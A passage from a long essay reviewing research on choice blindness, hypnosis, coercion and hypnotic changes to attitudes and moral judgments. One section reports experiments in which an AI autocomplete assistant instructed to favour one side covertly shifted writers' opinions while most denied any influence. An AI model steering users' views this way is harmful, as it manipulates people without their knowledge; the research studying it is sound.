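Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, tried the same thing before Argentina's 2015 presidential election. The 56 people interviewed face to face in Buenos Aires missed 60 percent of the altered answers, yet nobody who had planned to vote for one of the two candidates changed their mind. Some said that they felt too strongly to vote for the other side, or that the questions didn't cover what they really cared about. In an online version with about 3,100 people, 5 percent of those who saw altered answers changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9 percent of the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. So people can fail to notice that several of their answers have been switched to the other side and still keep the political loyalty that those answers supposedly express.

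### How long the change lasts

In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) asked 140 people at Lund University about policies such as moving control of schools from local councils to the state. A tablet program then secretly moved two of each person's answers to the other side of the scale. All participants read their apparent answers aloud, and half also gave reasons for them. Participants accepted about half of the altered answers. When they rated the same policies again a few minutes later, 73 percent of the accepted answers were on the opposite side from the original, and 41 percent still were about a week later. For unaltered answers, the figures were 11 and 12 percent.

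These percentages overstate the effect, because people had been less confident of the answers they failed to correct. The program chose at random which answers to alter, so a fairer comparison counts every altered answer, including those that people noticed. By that measure, the trick moved opinions about 13 points out of 100 within minutes and about 5 points after a week. The change was small but surprising, since nobody had given the participants any reason to change their minds.

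Giving reasons seems to have strengthened the effect. When participants accepted an altered answer, those who had explained it moved about ten points further than those who had only read it aloud. Kelman had similarly suggested in 1953 that stating a view changes a person's attitude to the extent that she silently adds arguments for it, and may have the opposite effect if she silently objects. But participants who gave reasons also corrected somewhat more of the altered answers, so the ones they accepted may have been those they cared about least. Across all altered answers, the difference was only about three points and could have been due to chance. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment with 232 people. Both experiments measured attitudes to particular policies, so they can't show whether anyone's values changed.

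### Writing with a biased assistant

An AI writing assistant can influence the opinions people express. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment by Maurice Jakesch in which more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. People whose assistant favored one side were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with that side as people who wrote without an assistant. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

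Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this up with two more experiments, published in *Science Advances* in 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes one in which 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing in schools. Some wrote alone, while others saw suggestions as they typed from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that the researchers had instructed to favor testing. Each suggestion was about 24 words long, and writers could accept it by pressing the tab key. Unlike the messages from persuasive chatbots discussed in later sections, the suggestions were not addressed to the writers and included no request that they change their minds. Yet people who saw them ended up almost half a point closer to the pro-testing position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone.

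The suggestions did contain arguments. In one example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view," and the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. To test whether the arguments alone explained the shift, the researchers had a third group read a list of them before writing. Reading the list had less effect than writing with the assistant, so something about the writing itself seems to have mattered.

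The other experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks in advance and then had them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Again, those who wrote with the biased assistant moved toward its position, while the control group did not. The researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others afterwards, but "nothing helped," co-author Mor Naaman said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. This also makes it less likely that participants were just trying to please the experimenter, since a warning about bias strongly suggests that the experimenter wants them to resist it. About three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, and most denied that the assistant had influenced them.

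Williams-Ceci mentions three possible explanations, which the experiments were not designed to distinguish between. Participants may have adjusted their opinions to avoid contradicting their essays, as Festinger would predict, or inferred their opinions from the essays, as Bem would. The suggestions may also have brought one side's points to mind and crowded out the other's, which psychologists call *biased scanning*. About 30 percent of participants in the experiment on testing accepted none of the suggested words, yet their opinions shifted too. That fits biased scanning well, though reading the suggestions may also have influenced what these participants wrote in their own words.

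Nobody has measured how long the shift lasts, but that should depend on which explanation is right. If the assistant only made one side's points easier to recall, its influence should weaken once the writer hears the other side. If she concluded from her own essay that she is against the death penalty, she may keep defending that view and find new reasons for it. Even then, she would have changed only her attitude to one punishment. The experiments did not test whether participants also came to care more about mercy, for instance by asking them about long prison sentences or how a school should treat a pupil who steals.

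## How hypnosis works and whether it can override a person's will

Someone who agrees to hypnosis knows that another person is about to try to change what she sees, feels or remembers, whereas people who write with a biased AI assistant mostly don't notice its influence. Even so, the changes under hypnosis may seem to happen by themselves. That feeling is one reason people have long feared that a hypnotist could take over someone's will. If he could, he might also be able to give her new values without her having any say.

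### What happens in a session

Orne (1972) writes in *Can a hypnotized subject be compelled to carry out otherwise unacceptable behavior?* that nobody, least of all a stranger, can hypnotize a person against her wishes or without her knowledge. Once she consents, the hypnotist begins the *induction*, in which he usually asks her to close her eyes, relax and attend only to his voice. The induction took 15 minutes in an experiment described in *The causal role of affect sharing in driving vicarious fear learning*. The hypnotist then suggested that participants would feel what another person felt, as if emotions could pass between them through an open window. After they had watched videos of that person, he cancelled the suggestion by telling them they were now only as open as they had been at the start of the session.

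The psychiatrist Martin Orne sorted suggestions into four kinds in *Hypnosis, motivation and compliance* (1966). In the first, the hypnotist might tell a person that she is falling backward and see whether she sways. In the second, he might tell her that her eyes are glued shut and challenge her to open them. In the third, he suggests that she will see something that isn't there or forget something that happened. The fourth, a *posthypnotic suggestion*, takes effect after the session, usually on a cue such as a clap.

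Orne thought that hypnosis changes what people experience, and that it doesn't necessarily make them more obedient. He reasoned that anyone can fall backward on request, so the hypnotist is interested in whether people fall because they feel something pulling them.

### Who responds, and how much the induction adds

Researchers measure hypnotizability by giving many people the same suggestions and counting how many each person responds to. *Can hypnotic suggestibility be measured online?* (Palfi, Moga and colleagues, 2019) used a scale with ten suggestions. People report what they did and how real it felt, and the two are combined into a score out of 10. Psychology students at the University of Sussex averaged 3.4 with an experimenter present and 3.1 alone at home. In the general population, scores follow a roughly bell-shaped curve, so most people respond to some suggestions and few respond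 to nearly all. Researchers usually call the top 10 to 15 percent highly hypnotizable.

The scores are fairly stable over time. Among the Sussex students, the correlation between two tests was 0.79 after a few months and 0.55 after more than a year, though the second figure is a rough estimate from a small group. *Modification of suggestibility*, from Hypnosis and Suggestion, cites studies in which people scored similarly up to 25 years apart. It also cites studies in which identical twins had more similar scores than other twins, so genes probably play some part.

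The induction makes people only slightly more suggestible on average. *Bayes to the rescue*, by Martin and Dienes, combined four studies and found that people responded to about one and a half more suggestions out of ten after an induction than without one. The effect varies considerably between people. *Hypnosis*, an overview by the psychologist Michael Heap, describes a study in which 46 percent of participants became more suggestible after an induction, 29 percent did not change and 25 percent became less suggestible.

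The induction method also hardly seems to matter. Heap describes experiments in which people pedaled an exercise bicycle while the hypnotist told them they were growing more alert, and others in which they breathed ordinary air that they believed was a gas with a powerful effect on suggestibility. Both methods worked about as well as relaxation. The name matters more, as Terhune and Cardeña (2016) report that an induction containing the word "hypnosis" makes people more suggestible than one without it.

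Most of the induction's effect may therefore come from what people expect of hypnosis. Kekecs, Csikos and colleagues (2025), in *Can Any Procedure Be Hypnosis?*, cite some research in which people needed an induction to respond to the more difficult suggestions. But they point out that the comparison groups knew they weren't getting hypnosis, so expectation could explain that difference too.

### A special state, a role or an unnoticed intention

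Psychologists disagree about why the responses feel involuntary. On one view, hypnosis puts people in a special state of consciousness that gives them unusual control over mind and body. Zimbardo, Maslach and Marshall defended this view in *Hypnosis and the Psychology of Cognitive and Behavioral Control* (1970). In their experiment, three hypnotized people tried to make one hand hotter and the other colder. Within two minutes, their hands differed by as much as 4°C, while six people who weren't hypnotized couldn't produce such a difference. But the hypnotized participants, one of whom was Zimbardo, had also had about ten hours of training that the others hadn't, so the experiment can't separate the effect of hypnosis from that of practice.

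Ernest Hilgard proposed that consciousness divides, so a hypnotized person may raise her arm without being aware of the effort, much as a driver deep in conversation steers without noticing. Orne's experiments fit this idea. He suggested to hypnotized people that they would not see a chair in front of them. Some said they didn't see it, yet walked around it. People pretending to be hypnotized were more likely to bump into it. So the hypnotized people weren't simply putting on an act, and some part of their minds was still keeping track of the chair. Critics reply that many hypnotizable people don't behave this way and that similar behavior occurs outside hypnosis.

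Other psychologists, including Theodore Sarbin and Nicholas Spanos, denied that a special state causes the responses. They thought that people use ordinary imagination and attention to act out the role of a hypnotized person as they understand it. These people aren't necessarily faking, because someone absorbed in a role can forget she is playing it. The sham inductions support this account, since a bottle of air could work only through what people believed about it. The account doesn't explain as well why, among people who all want to respond, only a minority see or hear things that aren't there.

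The *cold control* theory of Zoltan Dienes and Josef Perner combines parts of both views. They distinguish intending to do something from being aware of that intention. A woman who hears a mosquito at the hypnotist's suggestion is deliberately imagining the buzz but mistakenly thinks she isn't, so she seems to hear it. If hypnosis does only this, a person should be able to do just as much when she knowingly imagines something.

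### A suggestion compared with a plain request

In the *Stroop task*, people name the color a word is printed in. They are slower when the word "red" is printed in blue, because they can't help reading it. In earlier experiments, this mismatch slowed highly hypnotizable people less after a posthypnotic suggestion that the words would look like a meaningless foreign script. The suggestion seemed to have made them able to stop themselves from reading the words, but nobody had asked them to try doing so without it.

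In *Can unconscious intentions be more effective than conscious intentions?*, Palfi, Parris and colleagues had each participant perform the task three times, in random order: once normally, once after a clap that activated the suggestion, and once after being asked to deliberately imagine that the words were meaningless. In a pilot with 30 people, the suggestion reduced the delay by 34 milliseconds, while the request reduced it by only 9. This difference counted against cold control.

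The researchers then reworded the request to make it clearer that participants could succeed on purpose, and repeated the experiment with 48 highly hypnotizable people. The average delay was 100 milliseconds normally, 72 with the suggestion and 68 with the request. Participants felt more in control when following the request, as the researchers had intended. Those who improved most with the suggestion also tended to improve most with the request, which suggests that they were doing much the same thing both times.

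On this task, hypnosis changed how much control people felt they had but did not enable them to do anything they couldn't do when simply asked. The evidence isn't conclusive, because participants also reported feeling slightly hypnotized during the request. The pilot may have found the opposite only because its request was less encouraging, but nobody has tested that directly.

If the cold control theory is right, a person who carries out a suggestion is pursuing her own goal, even though it doesn't feel that way. She could refuse, and a hypnotist who wanted her to commit a crime would need her cooperation.

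### Orne and Evans's test of dangerous acts

In 1889, the French psychologist Pierre Janet described a demonstration at the Salpêtrière, a Paris hospital. In front of judges and magistrates, a deeply hypnotized woman stabbed people with rubber daggers and poisoned them with powdered sugar. After the visitors left, some students suggested to her that she was alone and would undress, and she woke at once. Orne thought that at some level she had known the murders were pretend.

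Later experiments used real dangers. In 1939, Loyd Rowland got hypnotized people to reach for a rattlesnake behind invisible glass and to throw sulfuric acid at an assistant. Of 42 people he asked without hypnosis, all but one refused even to come close to the snake. P. C. Young reported similar results in 1952. But neither researcher pressed the unhypnotized people as hard as the hypnotized ones.

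For a fairer comparison, Orne recruited people who had not responded to repeated inductions, and an assistant asked them to fool an experienced hypnotist by pretending to be deeply hypnotized. The hypnotist tested them along with people who really were hypnotized, without knowing which were which, so he couldn't put more pressure on one group or hint that he expected more of it. If the pretenders behave like the hypnotized people, the situation is enough to explain what both groups do.

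In *Social control in the psychological experiment*, Orne and Evans (1965) applied this design to Young's procedure at the University of Sydney. Participants first picked up harmless things, including a lizard and a tree snake. The hypnotist then asked them to pick up a red-bellied black snake, whose bite can kill, though he had silently lowered a sheet of glass in front of it. Next, they watched a coin dissolving in fuming nitric acid, and he asked them to take the coin out with their bare fingers and plunge their hand into soapy water. Finally, he told them to throw the acid in the assistant's face. During the hand washing, he had secretly replaced the acid with a harmless liquid of the same color.

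Other participants were awake and not pretending. The experimenter made clear to some that he expected them to comply, and to others that he expected them to refuse. He asked the hypnotized participants again the next day, when they were awake and couldn't remember the session. The table shows how many people in each group attempted each act.

| Group | Grasp the snake | Take the coin from the acid | Throw the "acid" |
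|---|---|---|---|
| Hypnotized | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Pretending to be hypnotized | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Awake, experimenter expected compliance | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Awake, experimenter expected refusal | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Hypnotized group, asked again while awake | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The sixth hypnotized person became upset at the sight of the lizard and never reached the dangerous tasks. Another group, which skipped the harmless objects, produced mixed results because the experimenters had treated its members inconsistently. Orne and Evans also asked some faculty colleagues to do the tasks outside an experiment, and none would even take the coin out of the acid.

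Hypnosis wasn't needed to get people to throw what looked like acid at a man's face. Five people did it while hypnotized and most of them refused the next day, which on its own would look like strong evidence that hypnosis can make people do terrible things. But all six pretenders, who were awake throughout, threw it too, and some threw the container as well.

In interviews afterward, nearly everyone who had complied said they had felt safe and had assumed that responsible scientists would not let anyone get hurt. Some thought someone had removed the snake's venom, others thought the assistant would duck, and one thought the assistant was an illusion made with mirrors. Orne illustrated this trust by noting that someone who has agreed to take part in an experiment typically asks "Where?" when told to do ten push-ups.

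The results don't rule out that hypnosis affects people's willingness to do dangerous things. The hypnotized participants recalled being more passive and less worried about the consequences than when awake. Nearly everyone in the first two groups complied, so the experiment could not have detected any extra influence of hypnosis on compliance. Orne and Evans drew no conclusion about real crimes, and they doubted that an experiment could settle the matter, because participants will trust an experimenter with almost any request he could ethically make.

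Differences in obedience should be easier to see when requests are less dramatic. Orne gave people a stack of postcards and asked them to mail one back every day. The more hypnotizable people did not send more. They also tended to arrive later for experiments, and in another study they agreed to weaker electric shocks than people who were hard to hypnotize. Even posthypnotic suggestions tended to be less effective than simply asking people to do the same thing. These findings don't rule out coercion by a determined hypnotist, but they count against the idea that being hypnotizable makes a person generally obedient.

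### The case for coercion

Some researchers thought Orne underestimated the hypnotist. W. R. Wells argued in 1941 that when a person refuses a suggestion, the hypnosis was too shallow or the technique was poor. The psychiatrist Milton Erickson took the opposite view, that anyone who complies must already have wanted to. Orne pointed out that no result could refute either view.

John Watkins argued more convincingly that a hypnotist could get a person to do something harmful by making her misperceive the situation, so that the act no longer seemed wrong. For instance, a guard convinced that his colleague was an armed intruder might shoot him in what he believed was self-defense. Orne replied that hypnotized people never entirely lose track of reality, as the experiments in which they walked around a chair suggest. That makes such a crime less likely, but those experiments don't prove that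 the guard would recognize his colleague in time.

Milton Kline offered evidence from outside the laboratory. He had hypnotists suggest to a lawyer, who had volunteered for research on hypnosis and the law, that he expose himself in what appeared to be a public place. The police had secretly kept the public away. The lawyer did it for some hypnotists but not for others. This was a serious risk for a lawyer, and it is harder to explain away than the acid. Still, he knew he was taking part in research, and he may have trusted the hypnotists he obeyed to protect him.

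The best-documented crime attributed to hypnosis took place in Copenhagen in 1951, when Palle Hardrup shot two men dead during a bank robbery. The psychiatrist Paul Reiter examined Hardrup and concluded that Bjørn Schouw Nielsen, whom Hardrup had met in prison, had hypnotized him many times and controlled him by posthypnotic suggestion. The court convicted Nielsen as an accomplice and treated Hardrup as mentally ill. According to Orne, the court considered Hardrup's delusions and the two men's long, intense relationship, and declined to rule on whether hypnosis had caused the robbery.

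Orne reviewed the legal cases and found that whenever a hypnotist had got someone to commit a crime, the two had a long and intense relationship, which he thought could explain the crime by itself. People commit crimes for lovers and leaders who have never hypnotized them. But Orne allowed that hypnosis may still have contributed. He compared it to a few drinks, which can give a person an excuse to do what they would otherwise be too inhibited to do. If both people believe the hypnotist is in control, the hypnotist may ask for more than he would otherwise dare to, and the subject may feel less responsible for doing it.

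The evidence fits this modest role for hypnosis better than it fits Wells's view. Nobody has produced a case in which hypnosis alone made an unwilling person commit a crime. Hypnosis might sometimes be the deciding factor in a relationship that one person already dominates, but experimenters can't ethically create such a relationship to find out.

### Acting against a value without losing it

Even if a hypnotist could force someone to commit a crime, that would not by itself change the person's values. The hypnotist gives Watkins's guard a false belief, and the guard shoots because he already values his own life and the lives of the people he protects. Someone who gives in to an irresistible urge resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who acts on a desire he wishes didn't move him.

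The Sydney students who threw the acid had not come to care less about the assistant's face either, since they were confident that he would be unharmed. Most of them refused to throw it the next day. Asking them again was the right kind of check, but their refusal is weak evidence by itself, because the experimenter's manner now suggested that he didn't expect them to agree. To find out whether hypnosis had changed their values, he would have had to test whether they had become less careful about other people's safety in general, and whether the change lasted for weeks.

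Most hypnotic suggestions aren't meant to have such effects. Each concerns one experience, such as an arm feeling heavy or a word seeming unreadable, and the hypnotist cancels it before the person goes home.

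## What hypnotic suggestion does to attitudes, tastes and moral judgments

Some researchers have used hypnotic suggestion to change how people feel about an ethnic group, a food or a stranger's conduct, and then checked what else changed. These experiments are the most direct evidence on whether hypnosis can change what someone cares about, but there are only a few of them, and most are small.

### Reversing a feeling to see what happens to the beliefs

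The American psychologist Milton Rosenberg wanted to know whether a change of feeling can change a person's beliefs. Researchers more often studied the opposite, giving people information about a policy and seeing whether they came to like it more. In an experiment published in 1960, Rosenberg changed the feeling directly and gave no information. *Hypnotically Induced Attitude Change, and Foreign Word Acquisition* (Buechele, 1977) describes the procedure. Rosenberg began with 32 highly hypnotizable people and trained 11 of them to forget a suggestion until he told them to remember it. All of them rated how strongly they felt about 31 values, and how far various things would promote or block each value. One participant might say that Black families moving into her neighborhood would somewhat promote equality but greatly harm security.

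Rosenberg then hypnotized the 11 and told each to feel the opposite way about two things, one that mattered a lot to that person and one that mattered little. For example, he told someone who disliked the idea of Black neighbors that they would now feel quite positive about it. He didn't say why, and he didn't tell anyone to think differently about how either thing would affect the 31 values. The other participants got the same suggestions while awake.

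Participants in both groups reported that their feelings had reversed, but only the hypnotized ones also changed their beliefs. Those participants now thought that the thing would promote values they had expected it to block, or block values they had expected it to promote, and they argued for their new views until Rosenberg lifted the amnesia two weeks later. Rosenberg concluded that people need their feelings and beliefs about a thing to be consistent, so a change in one tends to change the other. For example, someone who suddenly feels good about her new neighbors will come to believe things that justify the feeling.

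The hypnotized participants also rated the values connected with the issue as more important than before. Of all the results on hypnosis, this one comes closest to a change of values. But a participant who had come to care more about equality, for example, should also have thought differently about other issues that involve equality, and Rosenberg found no change in beliefs about anything he had left out of the suggestions. The issues he left out may have involved other values, but it seems more likely that participants gave a value more weight because it supported their new conclusion.

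Participants defended their new views, so in a sense they endorsed them, but they didn't know where the feeling had come from. That may also be why their beliefs changed. The people who got the suggestion awake knew why they were reporting a new feeling, so they had nothing to explain. The experiment can't separate the effect of hypnosis from that of forgetting, because Rosenberg trained only the hypnotized group to forget. It is also unclear how different the two groups were. *The influence of hypnosis on the recall of cognitively dissonant material* (Anavi, 1963) lists Rosenberg among researchers who showed that people who aren't susceptible to hypnosis can produce most hypnotic phenomena if they are motivated enough, which is hard to reconcile with Buechele's account.

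### Attitudes toward ethnic groups

Other early researchers gave people reasons along with the suggestion. Buechele describes two experiments by Glasner from 1953. In the first, Glasner lightly hypnotized 29 students and suggested that students like them were much more tolerant of Black, Chinese and Hindu people than the rest of the population. He asked them to show their true feelings on a later questionnaire, but to prefer the underdog when in doubt. Two weeks later, both these students and others who had received the suggestions while awake gave more favorable answers than students who had received no suggestions. Because Glasner had told them how to answer when in doubt, their answers could have changed without their feelings changing.

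Glasner's second experiment lasted five weeks. In eight sessions he gave students reasons to view the French unfavorably and Mexicans favorably. Only the hypnotized students became significantly more favorable toward Mexicans, mostly in the early sessions. The effects of the repeated suggestions persisted better than those of a suggestion he had given only once.

In a fairer comparison in 1965, Stachowiak and Moss randomly assigned 40 male students, some more hypnotizable than others, to hear an 11-minute talk against racial prejudice either under hypnosis or awake. Afterwards the hypnotized students rated Black people more favorably than the others did on scales between pairs of opposite adjectives. The difference was still there 15 to 18 days later, and the change lasted better in more hypnotizable students. But the two groups did not differ on a *social distance* questionnaire, which asks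 how close a relationship a person would accept with members of a group, for instance as neighbors or by marriage. Hypnosis seems to have made the talk more effective at changing what students said about Black people in general, but not at making them more willing to accept close relationships with Black people. If the hypnotized students had come to care more about equality, we would most expect to see it in their answers about social distance.

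The result is weaker evidence of an effect of hypnosis beyond demand characteristics than Buechele thinks. Both groups could tell what the talk was for, but only the hypnotized students had reason to think it was supposed to affect them unusually deeply.

Buechele's own experiment, at the University of Ottawa, included a check for this problem. He divided 50 highly hypnotizable students into five groups of ten and asked how they felt about Italians, using 30 questions with answers from 1 to 7. Two of the groups then heard a 15-minute hypnotic induction on tape and spent six minutes imagining a long trip to Italy and a close friendship with an Italian family. One of the two also heard suggestions that they would want to learn Italian words. Right after the session, both groups scored a little over 20 points higher than before, or about 0.7 points per question.

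After a vocabulary exercise, the students filled in a form that asked them to be honest about their feelings, and then they answered the 30 questions again. The group that had heard only about Italy lost about half of its gain, and what remained was too small to distinguish from chance. These students had also become more willing to have an Italian-speaking neighbor, but on that question they returned completely to their original answers. The group that had also heard suggestions about learning kept about 17 of the 21 points it had gained, as well as its greater wish to study in Italy. Nothing in the two tapes explains why one group would be so much more sincere than the other, and with ten people in each, the difference may be due to chance.

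Hypnosis may not have caused the gain even in the students who kept it, because no group imagined the trip while awake. A pleasant daydream about a country might improve anyone's opinion of it. The experiment also took place in one sitting, so it did not measure how the students felt a week later.

### A word that disgusts

In the experiments described so far, people knew or could guess which attitude the researchers hoped to change. *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe* (Wheatley and Haidt, 2005) reports an experiment that hid this aim from participants. The researchers hypnotized 64 highly hypnotizable people in small groups and suggested that they would feel a brief pang of disgust, a sickening feeling in the stomach, whenever they read a certain word. The word was "take" for half of them and "often" for the other half. The researchers also suggested that they would forget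 the instruction until they received a cue.

Participants then read six short stories about wrongdoing, such as shoplifting, stealing library books and sex between second cousins, in what was supposedly a separate study. Each story had two versions with the same meaning. For example, a congressman "will take bribes" from the tobacco lobby in one version and "is often bribed" by it in the other. Everyone read three stories with the word they had been hypnotized to find disgusting and three without it, and rated how wrong and how disgusting each act was from 0 to 100.

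Wheatley and Haidt analyzed only the 45 people who had forgotten the suggestion. When a story contained the word, these participants rated the acts 68 for disgust on average, compared with 43 when it didn't. Their ratings of moral wrongness rose less, from 65 to 74. The effect differed greatly between stories. The rating for the cousins rose from 43 to 68, while the rating for a man who ate his dead dog stayed the same. Another result suggested that the disgust was real. Assistants who didn't know which word was which offered cookies by asking "Would you like to take a cookie?", and people whose word was "take" accepted about half as many as the others.

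A second experiment tested whether the word simply put people in a bad mood. Wheatley and Haidt analyzed data from 63 of the 94 participants. Besides judging each act, participants rated something innocent related to the story, such as indoor shopping malls after the story about shoplifting. The word had no significant effect on those ratings. But its effect on moral judgments was also much smaller than in the first experiment. The average was 73 with the word and 70 without it, and the difference was statistically significant by one of the researchers' two tests but not the other.

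### Reasons invented for a suggested feeling

The second experiment also included a story in which nobody does anything wrong. Dan, a student council representative, chooses discussion topics that will appeal to both professors and students. Wheatley and Haidt expected participants to see that there was nothing to condemn and disregard their disgust. Participants rated the wrongness of Dan's conduct at 3 out of 100 when the story did not contain the word and 14 when it did.

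The average was 14, so most people still saw little or nothing wrong with Dan. But some condemned him and looked for a reason. One wrote that "It just seems like he's up to something," and another called him a "popularity-seeking snob." Others gave up on explaining and wrote that it was wrong but they didn't know why. One person was left out of the analysis because they remembered the suggestion. They reported that the word still disgusted them, and that they wondered about the feeling and then made up a reason for it.

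Anavi writes that people who carry out a posthypnotic suggestion often feel a strong urge to act, don't know where it came from and try to give a sensible explanation. According to Anavi, this first alerted Sigmund Freud to the importance of unconscious motives. Participants in Hall's choice blindness experiments also explained something about themselves without knowing its real cause when they defended moral positions they had never taken. Rosenberg's participants may have done the same, on a larger scale than Dan's critics, who gave only a sentence of explanation.

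Some people in these experiments invented reasons within minutes for a feeling that had nothing to do with the matter they were judging. Being able to explain a new view is therefore weaker evidence that a person's values have changed than we normally assume. An explanation is better evidence if it also commits the person to something, for example if the critic who calls Dan a snob goes on to judge other popularity-seeking organizers the same way.

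The disgust clearly did not change anyone's values, because the same person condemned bribery or theft more severely when the story contained one of two synonymous phrases than when it contained the other. Someone who had come to care more about honesty would have judged both versions more harshly. Wheatley and Haidt also didn't try to make the effect last, and they hypnotized participants again at the end to remove the suggestion.

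Whether disgust affects moral judgment is now in doubt. In 2015, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined 50 experiments in which researchers had made people feel disgust unrelated to what they were judging, for instance with a bad smell or an unpleasant film clip. On average, disgust made judgments harsher by only 0.11 standard deviations. Journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect, and when Landy and Goodwin corrected for this, the effect disappeared. It had looked strongest for tastes and smells, but in 2020 Eric Ghelfi and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment that used a bitter drink and the same six stories as Wheatley and Haidt's first experiment. They tested more than 1,100 people in several laboratories, and the drink made no detectable difference to their judgments.

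A pang of disgust triggered by a particular word in the middle of a story may influence a judgment more than a nasty taste beforehand, especially if the person has forgotten what caused the pang. So these failures don't directly refute the hypnosis experiments, but they do make it more likely that the first experiment overestimated the effect, as its smaller follow-up already suggested.

### Information that sinks in more deeply

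Hypnosis might also change attitudes indirectly, by making people more receptive to what they hear next. In *Hypnotic Suggestions Can Induce Rapid Change in Implicit Attitudes* (2019), Van Dessel and De Houwer tested this on implicit attitudes, the quick reactions people have before they think. These sometimes stay the same even after new information has changed a person's stated opinion.

In the first experiment, 60 students at Ghent University in Belgium read about two invented peoples, the civilized Niffites and the violent Luupites, or the reverse. Half of the students then went through a hypnotic induction led by Van Dessel, who told them that they would process the coming information "more strongly than you normally can" and that it would sink in more deeply. The other half did relaxation exercises and were told only to listen carefully. Next, some students in each group heard that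 the civilized people had since begun committing terrorist attacks and the violent people had begun giving away their possessions. The rest heard about local plants and animals.

The researchers measured implicit attitudes by having students sort names and words with two keys. A student who prefers the Niffites should be faster when Niffite names share a key with pleasant words. Among students who had only relaxed, the preference for the originally civilized people was about the same after the new story (0.17) as after the one about plants (0.16). Among hypnotized students, it was 0.01 after the new story and 0.22 after the one about plants. *Observation Oriented Modeling*, which reanalyzes the experiment person by person, interprets the prediction as being that hypnotized students would come to dislike the people they had first preferred. On average, they ended up with no preference. When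 asked directly, students in both groups said they now preferred the other people, the hypnotized students more strongly.

In the second experiment, 72 students repeatedly saw photographs of two men, Bob and Jan, one paired with pleasant pictures or words and the other with unpleasant ones. The researchers then told the students that the man paired with pleasant things was bad and the other was good. To measure implicit attitudes, they flashed one of the faces before a Chinese character and asked whether the character looked pleasant. At first, students in both the hypnosis and relaxation groups said yes 25 percentage points more often after seeing the man paired with pleasant things. After the new information, this advantage fell to about zero in the relaxation group and became a 24-point advantage for the other man in the hypnosis group. The difference between the two groups' changes fell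 just short of statistical significance. These figures come from the manuscript accepted by *Psychological Science*, which later published a correction to the article, so the final numbers may differ somewhat.

The relaxation group was not hypnotized, and nobody told its members that the information would sink in deeply. Perhaps saying this confidently would have worked just as well without hypnosis. Van Dessel also knew which students were in which group when he read them the information, and he could have unintentionally spoken more persuasively to those he had hypnotized.

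The suggestion contained nothing about whom to like, so it could at most have strengthened the effect of the statements that followed, as hypnosis may have strengthened the effect of Stachowiak and Moss's talk. Such an effect would matter for changing values if it also occurred with arguments about things people care about. These students had known of the Niffites for less than an hour and had no reason to care about them. The researchers measured the students' reactions immediately afterwards and didn't test whether they treated anyone differently.

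### A taste that researchers can switch on and off

Tastes are a better test in one way, because people already have them and act on them every day. *The nature and persistence of the effects of posthypnotic suggestions* (2023) reports an experiment on food that 50 people in Germany completed over video calls. The researchers accepted people of any hypnotizability, which they measured in an earlier session. They then hypnotized each participant and gave a posthypnotic suggestion to strongly desire healthy food. Participants rated 170 foods and shopped in a mock online supermarket for an imaginary week of quarantine, with no spending limit. Everyone did both tasks twice, once with the suggestion switched on and once with it off, in varying order across participants.

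Participants liked healthy foods more and put roughly 12 percent more of them in their baskets when the suggestion was on. They probably chose fewer unhealthy foods too, though the data are also compatible with no change. Their responses to foods that were neither healthy nor unhealthy stayed the same. About a week later, the researchers switched the suggestion on and off again without repeating the hypnosis, and the effects were about as large as before.

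The researchers also looked at how closely people's choices followed their ratings. For healthy foods the relationship did not change, so participants apparently bought more vegetables because they liked vegetables more. For unhealthy foods, participants became less likely to choose an item than their rating of it would predict. The researchers think participants were holding themselves back. Only the effect on healthy foods is a change of taste, since a person who resists a chocolate bar may still like chocolate just as much.

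This later test shows only that the cue still worked after a week. With the suggestion off, participants went back to their usual ratings, so there is no sign that they liked vegetables more in between. A person who values her health doesn't stop valuing it when a researcher gives a signal. The effect covered many healthy foods, but all were of the kind the suggestion named. Nobody asked whether participants had also become more willing to exercise or go to bed earlier, which would be better evidence that they cared more about health.

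The shopping was also imaginary, so participants didn't pay for the food or eat it. They did the same task with and without a suggestion about healthy eating, so they could easily have guessed what the researchers were hoping for. The researchers reply that people trying to please them would also have avoided neutral foods. That isn't convincing, because participants could have made the suggestion seem to work by adding more fruit and leaving the rest of the basket alone.

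The experiment most needed a group who were awake and were simply asked to choose as if they longed for healthy food. *Behavioral Persistence in Carrying Out a Posthypnotic Suggestion Beyond the Hypnotic Context* (Damaser, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2010) made this kind of comparison for a small daily task. Some participants got a posthypnotic suggestion, some a plain request and some both. The plain request alone produced a high level of compliance.

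### Who took part, and what they expected

Most of these results come from people who respond unusually well to hypnosis. Rosenberg picked the 11 people he hypnotized from an already highly hypnotizable group. Wheatley and Haidt screened large psychology classes, then dropped about a third of the people they had hypnotized, mostly for remembering the suggestion, because they wanted to study people who didn't know why they felt disgusted. Their averages therefore describe a small minority. In the food experiment, which was open to anyone, the more hypnotizable participants changed more, with a correlation of 0.52 for how many extra healthy foods they chose and 0.23 for how much better they liked them. Van Dessel and De Houwer invited only the more suggestible half of their pool to their first experiment. They admitted anyone to the second, and the effect was smaller, although they think the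 choice of materials may explain that.

A link with hypnotizability could mean that suggestion really changes some people's tastes, or that people who are eager to cooperate score higher both on the hypnotizability test, which relies on self-report, and in the experiment that follows. Orne's method of comparing hypnotized people with others who pretend to be hypnotized would help to separate these explanations, but none of the researchers used it here. Participants' reports that they forgot the suggestion don't rule out pretending, because a pretender would also claim to have forgotten.

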